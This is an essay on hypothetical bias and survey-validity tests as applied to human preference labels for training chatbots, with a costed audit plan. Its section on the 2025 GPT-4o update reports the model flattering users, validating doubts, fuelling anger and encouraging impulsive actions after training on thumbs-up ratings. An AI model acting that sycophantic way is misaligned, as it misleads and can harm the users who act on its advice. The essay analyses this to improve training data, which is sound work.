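A rater who picks the worse of two answers rarely faces any consequences, and so has one less reason to read both to the end. Similarly, someone answering a valuation survey can vote for a clean-up that would cost them $60 and enjoy feeling generous without ever having to pay. Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the choice is real.

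### The size of hypothetical bias

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 comparisons of stated and real payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of average stated payment to average real payment was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people overstated what they would pay by about a third. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25, and the high ones raised the mean to 2.60. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covers 462 comparisons from 87 studies and reports a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11. The common belief that people overstate two- or threefold fits the means but not the medians.

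Estimates in other reviews range from 1.2 to 3.13, according to Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. They differ partly because the reviews include different comparisons. Murphy and colleagues left out studies that asked for the stated amount in one format and took the real payment in another, because a change of format can shift the amounts by itself. An influential 2001 review included such studies. Its finding that questions about selling prices produce more bias than questions about payments depended on two extreme observations, both from one study that mixed formats.

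Reviews also differ in the share of their surveys that included a step meant to reduce the bias. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the mean ratio was 1.42 with such a step and 2.52 without one.

The bias seems to grow with the sum. Murphy and colleagues estimate that the ratio of stated to actual amounts is about 1 when people state $10 and about 2 when they state $32.50. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a group that happens to overstate a lot will also have a high stated amount. The reviews contradict each other on other causes. Three found less bias for private goods than for public ones, a fourth found more, and a fifth found no significant difference.

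For preference labels, the most useful finding is that hypothetical bias depends on what researchers measure. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choice experiments with more realistic choices. Many found that people overstated their willingness to buy, or how much they would pay in total, but did not misstate how they traded one attribute against another. A preference label is closer to a trade-off between attributes, since the rater says which answer is better, not whether either is worth having.

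That reassurance may not extend to moral questions. In one experiment, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The researchers suggested that people like to see themselves as good, and a survey lets them do so without paying. A rater who judges whether an answer is harmful may have the same motive.

### Why a small chance of influence could be enough

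Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that "hypothetical" is the wrong label for most surveys. They argued that what matters is whether a survey is consequential, meaning that respondents care about the outcome and believe their answers might affect it. If a question can't affect anything, no answer serves the respondent better than any other, so economic theory can't predict whether the respondent will tell the truth, please the interviewer or answer at random.

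If the answer might have an effect, the incentives are predictable. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw four conditions from this argument. Respondents care about the outcome, the authority can make everyone pay, the question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project, and more yes votes never make the project less likely. The expected gain from voting yes instead of no is then

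(increase in the project's chance of approval) × (its value to the voter − its cost to the voter).

Suppose a yes vote raises the chance of a clean-up by 1 in 10,000, and the clean-up would cost each voter $60. Someone who values the clean-up at $80 gains a fifth of a cent on average by voting yes, and someone who values it at $40 loses the same amount. Both do best by voting honestly, as long as their vote has some chance of affecting the outcome. But a fifth of a cent is little incentive to think for even a minute, so the argument gives more reason to expect honesty than effort.

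If payment is voluntary, a respondent who wants the clean-up can say yes to encourage a fundraising campaign and later let others pay. The stated amount will then be too high and the real donations too low, so comparing the two will overstate hypothetical bias. Choice experiments that test for this bias in public goods almost always use donations as the real payment.

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory by asking people in Quebec to vote on projects to plant rows of trees on farmland. The four treatments differed in what depended on the votes:

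| Treatment | Real payment? | How votes would decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | A rule that made each vote clearly separate from the others |
| 2 | Yes | An equivalent rule that made this less obvious |
| 3 | Yes | A rule that participants didn't know |
| 4 | No | Researchers would share the results with policymakers |

Willingness to pay did not differ significantly among the three treatments with real payments. It did differ in the fourth, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included only people who thought their choices had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

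This supports the idea that belief in consequences matters, although in theory even a small chance of consequences should have been enough. It is weaker evidence that the belief made people honest, because nobody assigned the belief at random, and people who trust policymakers to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't. Dropping participants also makes any remaining difference harder to detect.

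Carson, Groves and List (2014, *Consequentiality*) ran another field experiment, in which people voted on whether to provide a public good. They report results consistent with the theory. They doubt that the many experiments with plainly inconsequential questions reveal much about real valuation surveys. If they are right, the ratios in the meta-analyses may exaggerate the bias in a government survey whose respondents expect someone to act on the results.

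### Three survey remedies

The most common remedy in choice experiments is cheap talk, a script read before the questions that describes hypothetical bias, explains why it might occur, and asks people to answer as if the choice were real. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20%. That would reduce a ratio of stated to real values from 1.41 to 1.13, but it would also reduce an unbiased ratio of 1 to 0.8. However, they found that the script works better when the actual bias is larger.

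A lower stated value isn't necessarily more accurate. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues found 56 tests of remedies for choice experiments, and only about half compared the answers with more realistic choices. The rest counted a remedy as successful if it moved values in the expected direction. Cheap talk looked more effective in the tests without a realistic comparison than in the tests with one. In one study of apples, for instance, it reduced the bias for most attributes, but most of the reductions were not significant.

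Researchers can also ask people afterwards how certain they are, and count unsure yes votes as no. In a 1997 study, hypothetical donations exceeded real ones, but the gap disappeared when the researchers counted only people who were very certain. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that this method is more effective than cheap talk and can remove the bias or overcorrect it, depending partly on the cut-off. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes but only 40 would pay. If 41 of the 60 rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, a cut-off of 8 gives nearly the right answer. If only 25 choose 10, a cut-off of 10 undercounts the payers by 15. Researchers can't tell which cut-off is right without data on real payments.

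The remaining remedy is to stress that the results will be used. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies and found that this reduces the bias, as do the other two remedies. The evidence for this remedy is thinner, however, since only 17 of the observations collected by Atozou and colleagues came from surveys that explicitly asked about consequences.

Cheap talk and certainty cut-offs both depend on knowing which way people err. Economists usually expect people to overstate, so they can adjust the answers downward. A developer could warn raters that people tend to favour long or flattering answers, but the warning might also turn them against a long answer that is better. Certainty cut-offs also need a default option, which a comparison of two chatbot answers lacks.

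### What a rater has at stake

A rater can have three kinds of stake in a label: their pay, the label's effect on the model, and the result of using the answer. These can conflict.

Pay is often a real stake, but it may reward the wrong thing. Suppose a rater earns a 10-cent bonus for matching a reviewer's choice. The rater prefers the shorter answer but thinks there is a 65% chance that the reviewer chose the longer one. By that estimate, choosing the longer answer earns 6.5 cents on average, and the honest choice earns 3.5. The bonus gives the rater a reason to read carefully, but also to report the reviewer's likely choice instead of their own. That is useful when a developer wants raters to apply its guidelines, but not when it wants their opinions.

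Haghani and colleagues describe a payment scheme that might help, the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The scheme pays for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that proves more common than predicted. If 30% choose the shorter answer when the average prediction was 20%, those who chose it score well even though they are a minority. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. It removes the reason to copy the expected majority, but it doesn't separate considered opinions from shortcuts that many raters share.

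One label usually has a tiny effect on the model, because a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons. By Carson and Groves's reasoning, even a tiny effect could make honesty the best strategy, but preference labels don't meet their conditions. Many paid raters will never use the model, so they may not care about the outcome. A label also changes the scores of many answers besides the two on the screen. Vossler and colleagues prove that a series of votes encourages honesty if, among other conditions, each vote affects at most one policy and no other vote affects that policy, which isn't guaranteed for preference labels. A rater who wants the model to be briefer in general has a reason to choose the shorter of two answers even when the longer one is better.

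The last stake is living with the result. A user who asked how to treat a burn may follow the advice, while a hired rater moves on to the next pair. Overall, the two compare roughly as follows:

| Stake | Hired rater | User judging a reply to their own request |
|---|---|---|
| Pay depends on the label | Often | Rarely |
| One label changes the model | Hardly at all | Hardly at all, unless the model adapts to that user |
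| Lives with the result | No | Often, but usually after giving the rating |

### Users and onlookers

People who take part in a conversation judge it differently from people who read it later. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had 39 online workers hold 314 conversations with chatbots, each about 20 messages long. In half, the worker described an emotional experience, and in the other half, the chatbot explained a topic such as the piano. The workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they liked each conversation. For 96 conversations, three other workers read the text and rated it as if they had been the user.

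The correlation between the participant's rating and the onlookers' average was only 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the informative ones. One person who was excited about moving out west rated the conversation 1, while the onlookers' average was 3.67. Participants liked conversations more when they felt the chatbot's style matched their own (correlations of 0.75 and 0.67), but onlookers' ratings of the match did not correspond to what participants felt.

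Some of the gap is noise. The onlookers barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.25). Even at 0.25, the average of three onlookers could correlate at most about 0.7 with a perfect measure of the user's opinion. The correlations are also imprecise, with only about 50 conversations of each type, and the true values could easily be 0.3 for both.

The study provides little evidence about stakes, because the participants were also paid workers and none of them had to act on anything. It suggests that hired raters miss part of what users experience, even when they can read the whole conversation. Real users would probably differ from hired raters even more than the participants did, since real users also know why they asked.

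### Votes from real readers

If hired raters are a poor substitute for users, a developer could look at what people do when nobody is paying them to judge. In *Too Good to Be Real*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and sorted them into four levels of engagement. They asked four families of language models to write answers aimed at each level, and scored all the answers for logic, emotional appeal and memorable expression.

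When the models aimed for more engagement, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real readers tended to favor emotion and expression, and explicit logic was weakly associated with fewer votes. A formula trained to predict the target engagement level of the AI answers worked almost perfectly on other AI answers (a rank correlation of 0.95) but did not predict votes on real ones (−0.07). AI judges also did badly at ranking real answers directly. Claude did best, with an average correlation of 0.18, and the other three were at or below zero.

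Yet when 100 annotators compared AI answers with matched human ones and chose which they would rather like or endorse, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs. They did so even though they judged the human answer more likely to be by a person in 93.3% of all pairs.

The study doesn't establish that people say they like careful explanations but reward emotional ones in practice, because nobody posted the AI answers on the sites to see how many votes they would get. A more direct test would be to show annotators two human answers to the same question, one with many votes and one with few, and check how often they choose the popular one.

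Even if the annotators chose the unpopular answer, the votes wouldn't necessarily be the better measure. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signals of engagement, not as direct measurements of preference, partly because votes depend on how many people see an answer and when. Upvoting also takes almost no effort, and a reader can upvote a funny answer without believing it. Voting is real behaviour, but the voter has little at stake.

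### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI learned in 2025 that ratings from real use can also mislead. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

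An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while the user ratings score it 0.8 higher. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 − w, flattery gains

0.8w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.3w − 0.5.

This is negative until w reaches about 0.38, so training favours the frank answer below that weight and flattery above it. At the lower weights, the ratings may do some good elsewhere, for example by catching broken replies.

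Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

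The case doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment is only that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. But the test users were real users, and their approval gave no sign of the problem, while some of the hired experts noticed something wrong.

Timing is a plausible reason. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate the reply within seconds, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. The rating has almost no consequences for the user, even though a lot depends on the advice. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Asking some users to rate the advice again a few weeks later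 would bring the rating closer in time to the consequences, though many would not respond and others would have forgotten the advice.

### Answering to steer the model

Stakes can also make labels worse by giving people a reason to misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about the finished model and give whatever answers will bring it closer to their own taste. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting.

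Their simplest example has two raters and two possible answers. To make it concrete, suppose the answers differ in detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, and the developer chooses the answer with the higher total value:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total value if both raters are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
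| Total value if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, A wins and each rater gets a value of 0.5. If the first rater claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A appears worth nothing to them (0.5 − 0.5), and B wins. The first rater's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. In a labelling task, the first rater could make this false claim by choosing the colder of two equally detailed answers about 73% of the time instead of half the time. A similar lie works against a method designed to protect the worst-off rater.

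One dishonest rater among many can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose nine raters mildly prefer answer A, and the tenth claims the strongest possible preference for some feature of answer B that nobody really cares about. If the method adds up preference strengths, the tenth rater can outweigh the rest and leave everyone with an almost worthless answer. Having raters only choose between answers doesn't prevent this, because the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater chooses. A rater who would honestly choose one kind of answer 60% of the time can raise the score gap from 0.4 to 4.6 by choosing it 99% of the time.

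Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that prevents all such lies, can end up with only 1/k of the value the best model would provide. The proof uses a theorem about voting, which implies that a method no one can manipulate must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. Suppose the method follows one of ten raters, whose favourite answer is worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others. If another answer is worth almost 1 to all ten, the method provides a total value of 1 when nearly 10 was possible.

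As a compromise, they propose estimating each rater's weight on every feature and using the median instead of the average. Suppose five raters have weights on warmth of −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the first rater reports −20 instead of −1, the average falls from 1.8 to −2, but the median stays at 2. They also propose optimizing for the worst case within the margin of error of these estimates. With enough varied data from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater. As the number of raters also grows, the result approaches the best model.

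The guarantee assumes that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. In text it often can't, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. A median can also fail to reflect the strong, honest views of a minority, such as people for whom a certain kind of answer is dangerous.

These results are mathematical, so they show what a rater could gain by misreporting, not how many raters do it. A paid rater who will never use the model has little reason to misreport. An organised group voting on a public site has more reason, and so does a company whose own model is being compared. If people are told that their labels matter, they may read more carefully, but anyone with an agenda also learns that misreporting is worth the effort.

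## How to audit a preference dataset with survey validity tests

A rater may guess, skim, misread the question or try to steer the model, and the label looks the same in each case. Developers can estimate how common these problems are by mixing a few thousand test comparisons into ordinary labelling work. Many of the tests come from valuation research, where two sets of guidelines describe what makes a survey trustworthy.

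### Two guides for valuation surveys

The 1993 expert panel advised the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, on whether surveys could support claims for oil spill damage. The panel wanted researchers to interview a random sample of people face to face, describe the damage fully, and ask for a yes-or-no vote on paying a stated sum for a programme. It wanted interviewers to remind people before the vote of similar undamaged places and other uses for their money, and to ask afterwards why they voted as they did. The panel would call a survey unreliable if many people didn't answer, misunderstood the task or disbelieved the scenario. It would also call a survey unreliable if answers varied too little with the size of the damage, or if people didn't refer to the programme's cost or value when explaining their votes.

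The 2017 guidance by Johnston and colleagues makes 23 recommendations for a wider range of surveys, including choice experiments. They keep the panel's emphasis on pretesting, random sampling, follow-up questions and full reporting, but depart from it in several ways:

| | 1993 panel | 2017 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Survey method | Preferably face-to-face interviews | Depends on the study; telephone only with caution |
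| Valuation question | A referendum vote | Any realistic, binding decision rule |
| Quantity to estimate | Willingness to pay, because it gives lower figures | Willingness to pay or to accept compensation, depending on the decision |
| "No answer" option | Always | Not always |
| A failed test | One serious failure suggests an unreliable study | No single test decides |

The last row matters most for an audit. If a developer runs nine independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a sound dataset has a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of failing at least one, so rejecting a dataset after a single failure would be too strict. But a developer who weighs all the evidence at the end can explain away every bad result. Writing down the thresholds in advance helps prevent this. Johnston and colleagues note that some researchers want economists to archive their analysis plans before seeing the data.

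The panel also urged the government to value a few reference oil spills with great care, so that people in later surveys could judge whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing a reference one. Developers could similarly keep a fixed set of a few hundred comparisons and give them to every new group of raters. If the choices shift between groups, the raters or the instructions must be the cause, because the comparisons are the same.

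### Nine tests

The developer should draw the test pairs at random from the dataset, since easy pairs make raters look more consistent. It should then hide the test pairs among ordinary pairs. The size ladder in the table is the scope test for raters described earlier.

| Test | Data needed | Statistic | What failure suggests | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats | The same rater judges a pair again days or weeks later | Share of choices that match | Weak preferences, close answers or carelessness | A bias the rater applies every time |
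| Swapped order | Repeats with the answers' positions reversed | Match rate compared with ordinary repeats | Choices depend on position | Other shortcuts, such as picking the longer answer |
| Reworded prompts | Repeats with the same answers and a paraphrased prompt | Match rate compared with ordinary repeats | Choices depend on wording | A bias that both wordings share |
| Size ladder | Correct answers paired with copies containing one, three or ten planted errors, shown to separate groups | Increase, from one error to ten, in how much better raters call the correct answer | Raters missed errors or gave them too little weight | Whether raters notice other kinds of error |
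| Clearly worse options | A good answer and a damaged copy | Share choosing the copy | Inattention or a misread task | Poor judgment on close pairs |
| Cycles | One rater compares A with B, B with C, and A with C | Share of cycles, and their direction | Guessing, or different standards for different pairs | A bad standard applied to every pair |
| Adding-up | Judgments of two improvements, one at a time and together | Sum of the parts minus the whole | Scores can't reproduce the judgments | Which of the judgments is wrong |
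| Reasons | An open question after the choice | Share of reasons about the intended quality | Raters judged something else | Reasons invented after the choice |
| Later behaviour | Users' choices linked to what they did next | Share who use the answer they chose | The label records a first impression | Mistakes the user never notices |

Tests of order and wording need ordinary repeats, with nothing changed, as a baseline. Suppose 10% of raters always choose the left answer, 10% always choose the right one, and the rest repeat 68% of their choices regardless of position. Neither side wins more often overall. When the answers stay in place, about 74% of choices match (0.8 × 68% + 20%). When the answers swap places, the raters who always choose one side pick a different answer each time, and the match rate falls to about 54%.

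In a small survey, Ghafouri and colleagues made minor changes to the wording of prompts, and about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to content with the same meaning. Here too, we can't tell how much of the inconsistency came from the wording without knowing how often the same annotators would score identical prompts inconsistently.

### Clearly worse options

One option dominates another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. In a river survey, a plan that returns more fish and costs less dominates the other plan, and someone who picks the other has probably not read the card. A developer can create such a pair by copying a good answer and changing a correct date to an impossible one. Deleting a paragraph would work less well, because some raters like shorter answers.

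If raters guess on a share g of pairs and choose correctly on the rest, the damaged copy wins g/2 of the time. So if the damaged copy wins 4% of comparisons, raters guessed on about 8% of them.

PluriHarms allows a rough version of this test. On the four pairs in which Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher for harm in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%). Some of these raters may have disagreed with the researchers about which prompt was milder, whereas such disagreement is unlikely over an impossible date.

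Raters who expect obvious traps may look for them and skim everything else, so a good result on this test is only a minimum requirement. A bad result casts doubt on all the other labels.

### Cycles among three outputs

A rater who prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Economists call this transitivity, and Johnston and colleagues list it among the checks that researchers have applied to survey answers. If the rater chooses C over A, the three choices form a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce it, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

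Some cycles are only noise. Three comparisons have eight possible results, two of which are cycles, so a rater who guesses produces one 25% of the time. Now suppose a rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula and the answers have scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. The rater picks A over B with probability 0.75, B over C with probability 0.75, and A over C with probability 0.90:

| Cycle | Probability |
|---|---|
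| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.056 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.056 |

This rater produces a cycle about 11% of the time. Under the formula, the two directions are equally likely for any three scores, so a strong imbalance between them is better evidence of a real conflict than the number of cycles.

For example, suppose 70% of raters choose A over B because A is more accurate, 70% choose B over C because B is warmer, and 70% choose C over A because C is shorter. If the three choices are independent, cycles in this direction occur 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time, and cycles in the other direction occur 0.3³ ≈ 3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices best by giving all three answers the same score, so a reward model trained this way would not learn any of the three preferences.

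The same rater has to make all three comparisons, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single set of scores can represent all three rankings, even though each is coherent.

### Separate improvements and the whole

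The adding-up test checks whether people value the parts of an improvement, added together, the same as the whole. Suppose one group of households would pay an average of $60 to make a river safe for swimming and bring back its fish. A second group would pay $45 for safe swimming alone. A third group, told that the river is already safe and that they have paid for this, would pay $40 to bring back the fish. The parts sum to $85, $25 more than the whole. The third group has to start from a safe river because the fish may be worth more or less to people who can already swim there.

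Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) found in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* that people's answers about a bundle of water-quality improvements failed the test. They concluded that either the survey did not elicit truthful answers or people's true preferences don't fit standard economic theory.

Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, blames imprecise data. In Whitehead's analysis, the four parts sum to $1,114, which lies within the wide interval for the whole (upper limit $2,062). In a version that used medians, the parts came to $4,904 and the whole to $201, but even this 24-fold difference was not significant because the interval for the whole ran from $54 to $9,558. Data this imprecise can't settle whether the values add up. In a weighted version of the data, the share of yes votes for the whole programme did not reliably fall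 as the price rose. A developer should therefore run the simple tests first, since an adding-up test on careless answers isn't worth the money.

Binary labels allow a similar test. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, score gaps add up, so the odds of choosing one answer over another multiply. For example, an answer might have a factual error and a rambling introduction. Version 2 corrects the error, and version 3 also cuts the introduction. If 75% of raters choose version 2 over the original, the odds are 3 to 1. If 70% choose version 3 over version 2, the odds are 7 to 3. The odds for version 3 over the original should then be 3 × 7/3 = 7 to 1, so 87.5% of raters should choose version 3.

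Suppose only 78% do. The predicted score gap is 1.95 and the observed gap is 1.27, a difference of 0.68. With 400 labels for each of the three comparisons, the margin of error on this difference is about 0.39, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 labels each, the margin is 0.78, so chance could explain the difference.

A dataset can fail the test even if no rater's preferences are incoherent. For example, if a fifth of raters guess and the rest follow the formula exactly, the first two comparisons can come out at 75% and 70% and the third at 84%. Johnston and colleagues object that the test requires assumptions beyond the basic axioms of choice, and that people routinely violate such assumptions in real markets. Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, accept the test's theoretical basis but see practical problems. These objections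 carry less weight for preference labels, because the reward model is built on the assumption that gaps add up. If the gaps don't add up, for whatever reason, the model's scores will misstate some choice probabilities.

### Reasons and later behaviour

The 1993 panel wanted researchers to sort people's explanations of their votes into categories. Someone who votes no because "the oil companies should pay" may value the coast highly, so counting that vote as a low valuation would be a mistake. A developer could ask raters to explain 300 of their choices and have two people sort the explanations independently. If 80% of the explanations concern the quality the label is meant to measure, the margin of error for that share is about 4.5 percentage points.

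Johnston and colleagues warn that making a choice can influence answers to follow-up questions. A rater who picked the longer answer without reading it may later say it was more thorough. They add that there is no objective rule for excluding people based on these answers, and that those who remain may no longer represent the population. A developer who finds doubtful labels should therefore train one reward model with them and one without, and compare the results.

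The panel proposed checking surveys against real referendums on public spending. Researchers would ask people whether they would pay the average amount the referendum implied, then compare their answers with the vote. A chatbot developer can make a similar comparison when users act on the answers they have judged. When someone picks one of two email drafts, the software could record, with the user's permission, which draft the sent message resembles more. A match rate of 90% would mean the choice predicts behaviour well, while 55% would suggest it was little more than a first impression. People may also stick with a draft just because they chose it. To test for this, the developer could give a random half of users only the draft they rejected and measure how much more often they abandon it than the other users abandon the draft they chose.

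### Sample size and cost

To estimate a share p to within a margin m, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

independent observations. If raters repeat 68% of their choices, as in the small retest of chatbot preferences, estimating this rate to within 3 points takes

3.84 × 0.68 × 0.32/0.03² ≈ 930 repeated pairs.

Narrowing the margin from 3 points to 1 would take nine times as many repeated pairs. Results from the same rater also tend to resemble each other, which raises the number needed. If each rater repeats ten pairs and the correlation between one rater's results is 0.1, the number needed for a 3-point margin grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 930 pairs to about 1,770, or 177 raters. Comparing two match rates is less precise than estimating one. With 930 ordinary repeats and 930 swapped ones, the difference has a margin of about 4 points.

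The size of the dataset hardly affects these numbers. This is a reasonable plan for 100,000 labels, counting each written reason or follow-up with a user as one comparison:

| Test | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Hidden repeats | 930 |
| Swapped order | 930 |
| Reworded prompts | 930 |
| Size ladder | 500 |
| Clearly worse options | 500 |
| Cycles (300 sets of three) | 900 |
| Adding-up (one set of three versions) | 1,200 |
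| Reasons | 300 |
| Later behaviour | 500 |
| Total | 6,690 |

At $1 per label, the comparisons cost about $6,700. Checking the reworded prompts and planted errors adds $2,500 if there are 500 altered texts and each takes six minutes at $50 an hour. Thirty interviews with raters at $100 each add another $3,000. The total is about $12,200, or 12% of the cost of the dataset's labels. At $10 per label, the audit costs about $72,400, or 7%. For a million labels at $1 each, the same audit would add just over 1%.

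A developer with less money could start with hidden repeats and clearly worse options. Together these take 1,430 comparisons and check for both unstable choices and careless reading. Ghafouri and colleagues do not say how much testing is needed to improve the data noticeably.

### What public datasets allow

Most public datasets don't support these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because both include similar prompts that the same person rated. They report that more widely used datasets lack repeated items, varied wordings or records of when people answered.

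Even a rich dataset may not allow some tests. PRISM can't reveal cycles among the replies on one screen, because scoring four replies on a slider puts them in order. In MultiPref, four people judge each pair, so researchers can test whether raters agree with each other but not whether each rater would repeat a choice. Raters also had to justify their preferences, so researchers can examine their reasons. Compar:IA's votes can be checked for an overall preference for one side.

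Public data are better suited to auditing which features of an answer win votes, since this requires only the answers and the choices. Such audits produced the earlier findings that Arena voters favour agreeable replies to invalid moral or personal claims, that bold text wins votes on Compar:IA, and that irrelevant citations win votes on Search Arena.

Such audits can find suspicious patterns with little effort, and a preference for irrelevant citations is a fault whatever causes it. The audits are less useful for features that might be good in themselves, such as bold text. To assess a preference for bold text, a developer needs an experiment that changes only the formatting.

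### Raters who read the question differently

Raters who interpret "helpful" differently can each pass every consistency test, including a retest. One rater may take the word to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both can ignore the order of the answers, reject damaged copies and have no cycles in their preferences, yet they will disagree whenever one answer is more informative and the other is more comforting.

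Psychologists call a question measurement invariant if it measures the same thing in every group of people. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking this with interviews and with tests of differential item functioning, which show whether two otherwise comparable groups answer an item differently.

In a simple version of the test, two groups score ten replies for helpfulness. The second group scores nine of them about 5 points lower than the first, which suggests it is slightly harsher. But it scores the tenth reply, which offers sympathy and no advice, 20 points higher. After allowing for the general difference, the groups are 25 points apart on that reply, so "helpful" probably means something different to them. The test assumes that the other nine replies are a fair basis for comparison. If the two meanings of "helpful" affected all ten scores equally, the test would show only a difference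 in harshness.

PluriHarms is a good candidate for such a test because 100 people scored the same 150 prompts and filled in questionnaires about themselves. But the test would detect only large differences on a single prompt, because with 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test would also flag seven or eight of the 150 prompts by chance, so a researcher should repeat any striking result with new raters.

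For preference labels, a developer can ask narrower questions alongside the main one. The table gives invented results for pairs in which one answer is more informative and the other more comforting:

| Question | First group chooses the informative answer | Second group chooses the informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 80% | 35% |
| Which answer gives more useful information? | 92% | 91% |
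| Which answer is more comforting? | 12% | 10% |

The groups see the same qualities in the answers but connect "helpful" with different ones. They may understand the word differently, or they may disagree about what a chatbot should do. To find out which, the developer could drop the word and ask which answer the chatbot should have given. If both groups choose the informative answer about 60% of the time, the word caused the gap and the developer should rewrite the question. If the groups' rates stay near 80% and 35%, the groups want different things, and methods that represent both views are more appropriate.

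It matters which explanation is right, because the mix of raters can decide what the model learns. Bishop and Boyle note that when a survey description is confusing, people fill in their own assumptions, which widens the spread of answers and may or may not bias the average. If 70 of 100 raters take "helpful" to mean informative and the rest take it to mean comforting, the reward model will favour informative answers. If the proportions were reversed, it would favour comforting ones, even though nobody's view of a good answer had changed.

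These group comparisons work only if the developer knows which groups to compare. They would miss an interpretation shared by 10% of raters if those raters were spread evenly across ages and countries. Interviews can find it. If the developer interviews 30 randomly chosen raters, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them holds it (1 − 0.9³⁰). Johnston and colleagues recommend one-on-one interviews for sensitive subjects and for studying a particular problem in depth, because other people's opinions can sway members of a focus group.

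Before mentioning any definition, the interviewer should show raters a few of their own past choices, including some on which other raters disagreed, and ask what they were looking for. If a rater says that the chosen answer "would make the person feel less alone", the developer has learned a reason for the choice that repeated comparisons would not have revealed. The developer can then ask the other raters a multiple-choice question, with the candidate interpretations as options, to find out how many share that understanding.
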